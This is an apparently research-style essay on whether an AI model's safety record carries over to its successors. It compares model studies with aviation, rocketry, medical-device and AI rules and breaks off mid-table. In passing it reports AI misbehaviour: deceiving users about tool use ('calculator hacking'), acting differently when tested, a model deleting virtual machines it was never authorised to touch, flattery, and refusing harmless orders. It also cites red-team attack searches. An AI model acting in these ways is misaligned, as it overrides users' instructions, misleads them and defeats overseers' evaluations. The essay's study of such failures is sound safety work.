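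*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) found similar persistence in models that accept images. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 harmful prompts, half of them with images, and human annotators gave 82,256 ratings to the answers from eight models. Claude was the safest family in both generations and Mistral's Pixtral the least safe. But GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often than Sonnet 3.5. The size of these increases is uncertain because the paper gives attack success rates of about 5% for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-5 but describes the increase as 8%. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests outright, which may explain part of the rise.

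Newer models broke medical ethics less often in one study of hospital robots. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful orders in a simulated patient room, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. The rank correlation between release date and violations was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one. Violations fell steadily among Claude and GPT models and less regularly among Gemini and Qwen models.

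GPT models may well have improved in one study and worsened in the other, because the two tested different skills. One tested whether a robot recognises and refuses a harmful order, such as an order to ignore an alarm. The other tested whether an agent given a legitimate order carries it out in a forbidden way, such as by falsifying patient records. Improvement in the first skill does not show that later models are no worse at the second.

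Greater caution may also explain part of the improvement that Nakao and Takemoto found. Among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless orders, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them. They also found that size and release date explained nearly all the differences between families of open-weight models, although they analyzed only four families. Developers' methods may therefore contribute less to continuity within families than the persistent ranking of their products suggests.

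### Some weaknesses persist and others return

Code security can be tested more objectively, because researchers can run a program and attack it. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues had 32 models from seven families write programs for 119 tasks, with 100 attempts at each (*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, 2026). They checked whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack aimed at a particular weakness. In every family, the newest flagship produced more working, secure programs than the first flagship tested. Even so, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked but were insecure.

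Nearly every model from every company wrote programs with the same two weaknesses. In *log injection*, a program copies a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add false entries. In *HTTP response splitting*, an attacker uses line breaks in a similar way to control what a web server sends back. GPT-5 avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, but OpenAI's next flagship in the study lost part of that gain.

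Models that different companies trained separately are unlikely to share the same mistake by coincidence. The companies probably all trained on public code in which programmers often omit these precautions, though the study did not examine training data. The tasks did not mention security, so the models might have done better if asked to write secure code. Still, an assessor who had seen log injection in one version could predict it in the next with some confidence.

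Other weaknesses returned after an earlier version had nearly eliminated them, a change known as a *safety regression*. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote programs in which a number could grow too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than any of the other newest models. In these tests, GPT-4o's working programs never read past the end of a block of memory, while those of OpenAI's newest models sometimes did.

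One regression came from a more sophisticated solution to a text-search task. Earlier models looked for the exact words that the user entered. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek interpreted those words as a *regular expression*, a pattern written in a compact notation. This allows more flexible searches, but an attacker can submit a pattern that keeps the computer busy for a very long time. MCAS on the 737 MAX was also a new function that introduced a new kind of failure.

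Successive models from one developer can also keep making things up. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's models, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 still did it in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. Flattery could persist too if a developer keeps rewarding its models for answers that users like, because each new version then has the same incentive to flatter them, even if the developer trains it from scratch.

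### How many right answers does an update lose?

A new model with a higher score can still get questions wrong that its predecessor got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted these losses in updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and classed the updates as minor or as a new generation. The table gives the share of the older model's correct answers that the newer model got wrong.

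| Update | Type | General multiple-choice questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Minor | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Minor | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Minor | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | New generation | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | New generation | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% |

Llama's overall score on the multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.6 percentage points. But the new model missed 277 of the 951 questions the old one had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 259 that the old one had missed.

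These figures probably exaggerate how much knowledge the models lost in the updates. The older models answered only 28–42% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so some of their correct answers were presumably guesses. Models usually lost much less where they were already reliable. Qwen 2.5 had solved about nine in ten of the school mathematics problems, and Qwen 3 failed only 2.6% of the problems Qwen 2.5 had solved. Sheng and Lu also tested every model without letting it reason at length before answering, which many leading models now do.

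If developers could predict which questions an update would newly get wrong, they could send those cases to human reviewers or to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how much the two versions differed in the probabilities they assigned to the same words. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while differences between versions were more often useful for harder mathematics and programming. No sign was best for every task and update.

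Confidence also worked well only when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Among those questions, it ranked a lost answer as riskier than a kept one 82–85% of the time. Across all the multiple-choice questions, including those the old model got wrong, the figure was 59–63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests to the old model in three cases, but this clearly improved overall accuracy in only one, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. A company can use this method only while the old version remains available.

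Updates to leading commercial models can differ greatly in how many new errors they introduce. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' grades of how well passages answered search queries with grades given by people. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, 2.3% of all grades changed from right to wrong, compared with 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. The paper describes these as shares of the grades that had been correct, but its accuracy figures show that they are shares of all grades. About 5% and 48% of the previously correct grades became wrong.

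At least for this task, it would therefore be reasonable to carry over much more of the old record after the Gemini update than after the GPT one. A version's name is a poor guide to the size of the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash sound far apart, but the newer model lost only about 11% of the older one's correct grades. Developers seldom disclose how much training lies between two releases, so it is safer to run both on the same requests and count the differences.

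Whether a newer model is more accurate can also depend on its instructions. GPT-5 Mini was much less accurate than GPT-4o Mini with a simple set of instructions, but more accurate with instructions that divided the job into questions. A company that tests an update with one set of instructions may learn little about how the update will affect a customer who uses another.

### Replaying old conversations

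Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested replay with stored conversations from ChatGPT users who had allowed the company to use their data. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, including prohibited sexual content and deceiving the user about a tool.

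Replaying real conversations partly avoids the problem that models can recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests. It gave that label to only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their replay predictions before they looked at the results from real use. Overall, the predictions were no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misconduct would be as common as in GPT-5.2. Replay was more useful for the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it was more accurate than that assumption on eight of them.

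This is good evidence of continuity, since it was hard to find a better forecast than the old version's record. For a typical kind of misconduct, the rate varied more during one version's time in service than it did from one version to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the variation within a version. But the few largest changes came with new versions, and those matter most to an assessor worried that a new model will be much worse.

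The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast was too low mainly because the replay software did not match the software that served users. Without such mismatches, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since corrected the main mismatch it suspected.

Even with better software, replaying conversations will often miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misconduct in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies, and their later check found none. But at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure just below that limit could happen 75,000 times a day if one version handled all the traffic. OpenAI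 acknowledges that traditional tests are better for rare but severe risks.

Replay is also harder for agents, because their work depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses of the tools that agents use to access them. When it could draw on the original transcript, code and other records, a model asked to tell simulated runs from real ones did no better than chance.

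This kind of replay seems to have found real problems before the release of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, GPT-5.6 in rare cases took or attempted actions that users had not asked for. In one replayed case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped running programs and removed working files.

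Outside researchers can do a rougher version of this with public conversations. Using WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two GPT-5 models would do better on a given kind of misconduct. People's requests have changed since then, which probably made the predictions worse.

### Why old failures make a flattering test

Software engineers usually keep a *regression suite*, a set of tests for faults they have found before, and run it on every new release. OpenAI has a similar set called "Challenging Prompts", made up of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether results on these prompts could predict if a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common after release. Among kinds whose rate changed substantially, the results predicted the direction correctly only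 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replaying ordinary conversations.

How a developer chooses such prompts may explain part of this. Suppose an old and a new version each fail on 1% of requests, and the failures are unrelated. The developer collects 1,000 requests that the old version failed on and tries them on the new one, which fails on about ten. The new version looks 99% safer although it is no safer. The developer can correct for this by also collecting requests that the new version fails on and trying them on the old one, as Mitra did with Gemma.

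A regression suite can still show whether a known fault has returned. For example, it would have caught the return of the memory errors in OpenAI's generated code. But passing the suite is little evidence that a model is free of faults nobody has seen yet.

In a system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human testers. If OpenAI selected those requests because earlier models had handled them badly, the comparison favours the newer model.

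The figures reported for an older model can also change. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI notes that results for models still in service come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the results published at launch. This helps someone deciding whether to switch today, but makes it harder to compare successive releases across system cards. Some comparisons also concern the product built around the model. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models did, but this does not show that the model's weights are safer.

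Frequent releases also increase the risk of approving a bad version, because every check has some chance of doing so. Suppose a developer requires 95% confidence that a version's failure probability is below some limit. A version just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. If twenty such versions were checked, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) shows how this risk accumulates for AI systems that analyse data, and describes a procedure that keeps the total risk below a fixed level however many updates there are.

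One simple way to achieve this is to make each check stricter than the last. If the developer accepts a total error of δ, it can allow an error of δ/(k(k + 1)) for the kth version, because these amounts never add up to more than δ. With δ at 5% and a highest acceptable failure probability of p, the first version would need about 3.7/p independent tests without a failure, and the twentieth about 9.0/p, or roughly two and a half times as many. That increase may be practical for automated tests, but less so for evidence that comes only from months of use.

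### Old faults disappear, and so does knowledge of them

The low transfer between Gemma generations gives some support to developers who rely on frequent replacement. If most faults disappear with the version that had them, an undiscovered fault will do harm for months instead of decades. Tricks that attackers share online may also stop working at the next release.

But developers lose their knowledge of faults at the same time. Suppose an old version has 1,000 faults and its developer has found 600. If the developer could repair those and change nothing else, 400 would remain. If it instead trains a new version that also has 1,000 faults and shares 7% of them with the old one, it will know about only 42 of the new version's faults. Nor can the developer tell from its list of old faults whether a new version will have far fewer faults to begin with, as Gemma 4 seems to have had, or more,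 as Gemma 3 may have had.

More general knowledge lasts longer. Cybercrime remained a weak point through three generations of Gemma, and log injection was one in nearly every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, so a tester who knows these patterns has a good idea of where to look next. Methods of searching for attacks also last. Mitra's program found working attacks on all four generations, and each search took only about four hours. A developer can run the same search before release, when attackers can't yet do so.

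## How do safety rules count experience from before a design change?

Regulators in older industries have long had to decide how much of a design's record still counts after the maker changes the design. Makers have less reason to fix known faults if every repair erases years of evidence, but if the whole record still counts after any change, a maker can use one design's good record to win approval for another. Existing rules range from counting almost none of the earlier record to counting almost all of it.

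### Industrial controls: only an identical system counts

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronic systems that keep industrial plants and machines safe. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. An emergency shutdown system at SIL 2 must fail less than once in 100 demands, and one at SIL 3 less than once in 1,000. Daniels and Tudor reproduce an annex that gives the operating history needed for each level. SIL 2 with 95% confidence requires 3,000 demands without a failure, or 30 million hours without one for a system that works continuously.

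Software needs more than hours of service to count as proven in use. A supplement to the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), requires engineers to document every combination of inputs, order of execution and timing that will occur in the new use. They must also show that these combinations occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency, on identical hardware. Even a perfect match supports only SIL 1 or SIL 2, so no amount of service is enough by itself for a function that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands.

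The supplement explains that engineers often reuse software in an application slightly different from the one it was written for. The best-known failure of this kind is the loss of the first Ariane 5, which was caused by a reused guidance unit.

A chatbot could easily meet the requirement for hours. If each message counted as one minute of operation, ChatGPT would reach 30 million hours in about 17 hours at its mid-2025 rate. But no developer could list every combination of words that users will type, let alone show that each will be as common as before. The IEC warns that showing this can be difficult even for software that reads an analogue signal or a clock. Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours across copies, because running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that any of them will run for two hours.

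The standard is less strict about equipment as a whole. According to a support page from the equipment maker Omron, a proven-in-use claim relies on analysis and testing as well as historical data if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way. Engineers can also qualify software by other routes, such as developing it to the standard from the start. IEC 61508 therefore allows a new version, but the developer has to justify it almost entirely without the old version's record. Salako and colleagues object to this strictness.

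### Aviation software: some credit, if the owner can explain the changes

DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, lets an applicant use service history for "some" of the credit needed for certification. It doesn't set a required number of hours. Assessors consider how well the owner tracked versions, how reliably users reported problems, how similar the earlier use was to the planned use, and what changed over that time. These conditions are meant to exclude software whose long record is uninformative, for example because nobody reported its failures.

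Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of operating experience after any software change, unless engineers can show that the change does not invalidate the earlier data. Repairing a fault also restarts the count. A program that ran for 10,000 hours without a failure deserves more trust than one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten faults fixed. Neither has a known fault at the end, but the second will probably reveal more faults in the next 10,000 hours.

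This test is hard for a newly trained model to meet. An engineer who changes one module of a flight computer can often show that the other modules do not depend on it, but retraining can alter any of a model's answers.

Daniels and Tudor report industry pressure to accept commercial and open-source software in safety-critical systems based on its service history. Aviation standards bodies have asked a joint committee to write guidance on this, so the rules for aircraft may become more lenient.

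### Rockets: seven flights without a change

NASA required seven successful flights of Block 5, a variant of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, in the configuration that would carry astronauts before it let them fly on it. Falcon 9 had already flown about 50 times when the first Block 5 took off in May 2018, but none of those flights counted towards the seven. SpaceX had been changing the rocket almost continuously to improve it. In September 2016 one had exploded on its launch pad because of a problem with its helium tanks, which SpaceX then redesigned. By freezing the configuration, NASA ensured that astronauts would fly on the same design that had made the successful flights.

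On their own, seven successful flights rule out only failure probabilities above about one in three at 95% confidence (solving (1 − p)⁷ = 0.05 gives p = 0.35). NASA's target was a chance of losing the crew no higher than one in 270 per mission. If the escape system saved the crew in nine out of ten rocket failures and nothing else could kill them, the rocket could fail once in 27 flights and still meet that target. Demonstrating that failure rate with the same confidence would take about 80 flights without a failure. Most of NASA's confidence therefore had to come from analysis, ground tests and inspection, with the flights as a check for mistakes that these had missed.

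Under NASA's policy for uncrewed missions, a rocket can qualify to carry the most valuable spacecraft after 14 consecutive successes in a common configuration, or after as few as three flights if NASA's engineers examine the design in much more depth. Even 14 successes are a modest test, because a rocket with a 1-in-20 chance of failing on each flight has a 49% chance of passing it.

An AI developer could apply the same principle by fixing a model's weights, instructions, tools and filters before giving it more dangerous work. Any retraining would restart the count. The delay might be short, because a popular model can complete many tasks in a week. But seven successful tasks from one customer would be a much weaker check than seven launches.

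### Twin-engine aircraft: service hours or a substitute for them

In 1953 US regulators restricted twin-engine airliners to routes within 60 minutes of an airport, because piston engines failed often enough that both might stop on one flight. Jet engines proved much more reliable, and from 1985 the FAA approved some twin-engine jets for longer routes. These approvals are known as ETOPS.

The FAA's present rule usually requires the world fleet of an aircraft-engine combination to complete at least 250,000 engine-hours before the combination can qualify. For routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, the engines must shut down in flight no more than 0.02 times per 1,000 engine-hours. An engine type that just met this limit would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, so regulators have some failures from which to estimate the rate. Twenty twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours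 a year, would need about 19 months to complete the required engine-hours.

The FAA may accept fewer hours if the maker offers compensating evidence, including experience with the engine on another aircraft. But a significant part of the total hours must come from the aircraft under review. This is one of the few rules that explicitly let a maker combine old and new experience, though it gives no formula for combining them.

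Boeing wanted the 777 to fly these long routes from its first day in service, when it would have no service hours. The FAA agreed to accept tests and analysis instead, including 1,000 flight cycles on an aircraft and 3,000 simulated cycles on an engine in a ground rig. Boeing also had to show how the new design avoided problems from its earlier aircraft. The FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180-minute routes on 30 May 1995, and United Airlines began passenger service on 7 June.

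The tests could not provide the statistical evidence that 250,000 hours would. By the rule of three, demonstrating a limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours takes 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown, far more than the tests provided. The tests were useful because engineers had chosen them to provoke known kinds of wear and assembly error, and because Boeing had used the record of earlier aircraft as a list of faults to eliminate.

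The results were good but imperfect. In 1997 British Airways temporarily withdrew its 777s from transatlantic routes because of bearing wear in the gearboxes of their General Electric engines. In January 2008 another of its 777s lost thrust in both of its Rolls-Royce engines shortly before landing at Heathrow. Ice had formed in the fuel system during the flight from Beijing and blocked the flow of fuel. All 152 people on board survived.

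The Heathrow accident exposes a weakness in counting engine-hours. If each engine independently shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, the chance that one stops during a ten-hour flight and the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about one in 40 million. But ice in the fuel can affect both engines at once, and a good record for single engines is little evidence about that risk. Regulators do consider common causes in design reviews, but this one appeared only after 13 years of service.

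For AI developers, the 777 is the most encouraging precedent. It allowed a new design to start demanding work immediately, provided that the maker had identified what went wrong with earlier designs and could test the remedies. An AI developer could likewise collect the failures of earlier models and test new ones for them. But the 777's engineers knew how an engine wears out and could reproduce that wear in a ground rig, while AI developers often cannot explain why a model failed. A new model can also have many faults that tests based on earlier failures would not reveal, as the Gemma attacks showed.

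### Changed aircraft: new rules only where the change matters

A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft needs a new type certificate if US regulators find the change so extensive that they would have to investigate substantially the whole design again. Otherwise the manufacturer can amend the old certificate.

Manufacturers once had wide freedom to keep using the safety requirements that were in force when the original type was approved. An aircraft developed in stages over decades could therefore remain under much older rules than a new competitor. The FAA's *changed product rule*, adopted in 2000, made the latest requirements the default. A manufacturer can still use older ones in three main cases:

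- The change is not significant, which means that the general configuration, the principles of construction and the assumptions behind the original certification all remain valid.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the latest requirement would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

FAA guidance lets manufacturers cite service experience to support the last of these exceptions. For example, millions of safe flights with an old door design can be a reason to keep it when the aircraft gets new engines. The old record then counts in full for the parts that stay the same.

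The 737 MAX showed how hard it is to divide an aircraft up in this way. MCAS was a small addition, but it changed how the sensors, the tail and the crew interacted. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. It recommended that regulators assess how each change affects the whole aircraft. In December 2020 the US Congress told the FAA to revise its process along these lines.

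Congress also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. When two further MAX variants missed the deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. The safety argument for the exemption was that pilots who switch between variants may make mistakes if the warnings differ. The same argument can keep an old design in use long after engineers have found a better one.

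A newly trained flagship model would probably need the equivalent of a new type certificate, because assessors would have to investigate almost all of it. The developer may have kept the architecture and most of the training data, just as the 737 MAX kept much of the older 737, but nobody can yet identify which weights handle medical questions and show that they are unchanged.

### Medical devices: equivalent to the last one

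The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more lenient rule. Under its 510(k) route, a maker can sell a new device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Littlewood and colleagues compare this with a French railway rule that requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before.

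Congress created the 510(k) route in 1976, in a law prompted partly by injuries from a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield. The law required thorough review of the riskiest new devices, but the 510(k) route spared makers from repeating that review for products much like those already in use. This also let new companies compete with established ones.

A predicate may itself have reached the market as the equivalent of an earlier device, which may have done the same. A 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* traced the chain of predicates behind DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball moving in a metal cup, through 95 devices over more than five decades. Some of those devices had already gone out of use because they failed too often. DePuy did not have to run a clinical trial of the ASR XL before selling it. The company recalled its ASR implants in 2010. By then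 about 93,000 patients had received one, and about one in eight needed a replacement within five years.

Small differences can add up along such a chain. If each device fails 5% more often than its predicate, a difference few trials could detect, the twentieth device after the original fails 2.7 times as often as the original. Hip implants took decades to accumulate such changes, but at the recent pace of Claude Opus, twenty releases would take about three years. A developer can reduce the danger by comparing each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor, if it keeps the reference model and the conditions for testing it.

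The chance of a mistake also grows with each comparison, as it does when a developer checks many releases. If each comparison gives 95% confidence that the new version is no worse, and errors are independent, the chance that ten comparisons in a row are all right is about 60%. One mistake would not necessarily make the last version worse than the first.

A newer FDA procedure deals with repeated changes more directly. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The maker describes what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what results are acceptable. It can then make those changes without a new application. This suits an AI system that reads X-rays and is occasionally retrained for the same task. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because developers train new models partly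 to gain abilities the old ones lacked.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the closest AI equivalent to a predicate. Developers can sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires developers to always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must complete a full assessment before releasing a model, but they need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

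The requirements are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The developer decides this separately for each risk, and must meet three conditions:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
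- It knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards, and has no other reason, that would lead it to expect a material increase in risk.

A model that qualifies does not need evaluation by independent outside experts for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, its developer also does not have to send regulators an updated report every six months.

The benchmarks in the second condition measure what a model can do, and lower scores count as safer. This makes sense for the four named risks, because a model that can answer fewer questions about viruses is less able to help someone make a weapon. But developers release most new flagships because they are more capable than their predecessors, so these models cannot qualify, however well the predecessors behaved. The provision is more useful for smaller or cheaper models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, might qualify by comparison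 with the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon.

The code also partly guards against long chains of equivalence. A reference model must have completed the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. Read strictly, this means a newer model that skipped part of the assessment by claiming similarity cannot be the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, developers have six months to find another or complete the assessments they skipped. That is reasonable for a product that changes slowly, but the developer of an Opus-like line could release three more flagships in that time.

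The exception for older models resembles the FDA's treatment of devices sold before 1976 but is somewhat stricter, because the developer must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. But the code sets no minimum period of use for any reference model. A model could complete its assessment, go on sale and become a reference on the same day, so it can be called "safe" on the basis of its assessment, without a record of safe operation.

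Safety rules count past problems more readily than past safe operation. Developers must consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models when they look for risks in a new one, and such an incident can require them to update the new model's report. The FAA did much the same with the 777, making Boeing do extra work because of earlier problems but giving the new aircraft little credit for earlier safe hours.

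*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* counts the same model with different tools or safeguards as different versions, while some engineers use "version" to mean one set of weights. The broader definition matters because giving an old model new tools can be as dangerous as retraining it. If a developer deliberately makes a change that requires an updated report, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the change. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which is about half of the 57 days that recent Opus versions spent as the flagship.

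### California lets developers define a substantial change

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize in the report how they assessed catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people.

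The law does not define "substantial modification", but large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report. They must comply with that framework, and publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days. A developer could choose a high threshold, but outsiders could see and criticise it. Anthropic has proposed a transparency standard with similar wording, under which developers would update a model's published safety information if they substantially modified the model.

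SB 53 requires the same report for a new model and a substantially modified one, and it neither grants nor refuses credit for an earlier model's record. It therefore mostly avoids the question that the older rules try to answer, which is how much experience from before a design change should count. The legislature's stated concern was that some developers were not reporting enough for the public to judge the risks, and a report can address that concern without showing whether the model is safe.

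The law is stricter than the 510(k) route in one respect, because its computing threshold counts the original training plus all later training that the developer adds. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 2 × 10²⁵ in later updates, the model crosses the threshold, though neither stage would do so alone. A developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one large change into many small ones.

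### What triggers a new evaluation at the developers

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code. Every model within its scope undergoes evaluations before deployment to check whether it may have reached a higher level of risk. Lessons from other deployed models count as evidence but do not replace these evaluations. OpenAI also treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and instructions may later reveal more. It can therefore raise its assessment of a model's risk even when the weights have not changed.

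The company's separate *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers changes in deployment as well as new models. For example, letting customers retrain an existing model can require a new review if the old safety report no longer fits. A minor update can also require one if it is unexpectedly capable.

Other developers have used numerical triggers. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully assessed model, or after six months of accumulated improvements. A series of small updates would therefore have eventually triggered a full assessment.

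These triggers are meant to detect dangerous new abilities and are less suited to detecting a loss of reliability, which can occur without any gain in ability. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering did not need four times the effective compute. A developer needs a separate trigger for such losses, and the simplest is to test every change to the weights or standing instructions, however small.

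### A modification or a new design?

The table applies each rule, by analogy where necessary, to two common changes: releasing a newly trained flagship model that is more capable than its predecessor, and giving an existing model a new safety filter without changing its weights.

| Rule | Newly trained flagship | Same weights, new filter |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | New design, with no credit for past use | Also a different system, so past use earns little credit without further analysis |
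| Aviation software standard | New design in practice | Modification, if the developer can show what the filter leaves unchanged |
| NASA's rule for crewed flights | New configuration, so the count restarts | Probably a new configuration too, unless NASA judged the change minor |
| Long-range twin-engine flights | New design, which needs its own hours or a substitute test programme | Modification |
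| Changed aircraft | Probably a new type | Modification |
| FDA's 510(k) route | Possibly a modification, if the intended use is the same and the new abilities raise no different safety questions | Modification, perhaps with no new application |
| EU code | New full assessment | New assessment only if the change is material |
| California's SB 53 | New report | New report only if the developer considers the change substantial |

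Most of the rules would treat the flagship as a new design, which is reasonable because so many individual answers change between versions. The main exception is the 510(k) route. "General assistant" is so broad an intended use that almost any chatbot could share it with its predecessor, so the outcome would depend on whether the FDA thought new abilities raised new safety questions.

The rules differ more on the filter. IEC 61508 and NASA would start from the fact that the system is no longer identical, and the others from what the filter can affect. The second approach fits the evidence better for a filter that can only block answers, and strictly restarting the count might discourage a developer from adding one.

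## When does releasing more often make a system safer?

Delaying a design change can do harm, although most safety rules require makers to justify only the change itself. Suppose a developer has found a way to stop a model from giving dangerous advice about drug doses, and the fix needs new weights. If the developer releases a version every 57 days, as Anthropic recently has with Claude Opus, a fix that is ready at a random time reaches users about a month later on average. With one release a year, users would face the danger for an average of six months after the fix was ready.

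Frequent releases can also be smaller, which makes a new fault easier to trace. If a developer makes a hundred changes a year and releases them together, engineers who find a new fault have a hundred possible causes to check, compared with about eight if releases are monthly. Mozilla's *Rapidity* (2011) argued that frequent releases improve quality, in defence of the six-week schedule just adopted for the Firefox browser. According to *Rapid releases and security*, developers feel less pressure to rush in an unfinished feature when the next release is only six weeks away. An AI developer with a similar schedule could leave out a training method it had doubts about and lose little time.

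When a release goes wrong, a developer can quickly restore a recent version if it still has one on its servers. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o after an April 2025 update made the model flatter users, while US airlines had to do without the 737 MAX for 20 months. Frequent releases also give a team useful practice. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports, from interviews with two Mozilla engineers, that repeating the same release process so often led the team to automate it fully. A practised team can also act fast in an emergency. Mozilla's *Rapidly Leveling up Firefox Security* describes a fix that took less than 21 hours, for an attack demonstrated at the hacking contest Pwn2Own.

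Each release also tests the developer's process, so six releases a year provide more evidence about that process than one. The gain is smaller when versions are correlated. But a release makes users safer only if it removes more danger than it adds.

### A model of the release interval

A simple model can illustrate this trade-off. Suppose each release adds a₀ faults however little has changed, because combining changes or retraining a model is disruptive. It adds b more for every month since the last release, because more work brings more mistakes. A fault takes d months to find, and the developer fixes it at the next release. If there are T months between releases, new faults arrive at an average rate of a₀/T + b per month. Each one lasts for d months until someone finds it, plus an average wait of T/2 for the next release. Multiplying the rate of arrival by the time each fault lasts gives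 the average number present:

live faults = (a₀/T + b)(d + T/2)

This expands to a₀d/T + bT/2 + a₀/2 + bd. Only the first two terms depend on T. As releases become rarer, the first term falls and the second rises, and their sum is lowest when they are equal, at T = √(2a₀d/b).

With a₀ = 4, b = 2 and d = 3, the best interval is about 3.5 months, with 14.9 live faults on average. Releasing every month or every twelve months raises the average to 21. Releasing every two months or every six months gives 16, so the exact interval matters little near the best one. The table shows how the answer changes with other invented values.

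| Case | a₀ | b | d (months) | Best interval (months) | Live faults at best interval | Monthly releases | Yearly releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
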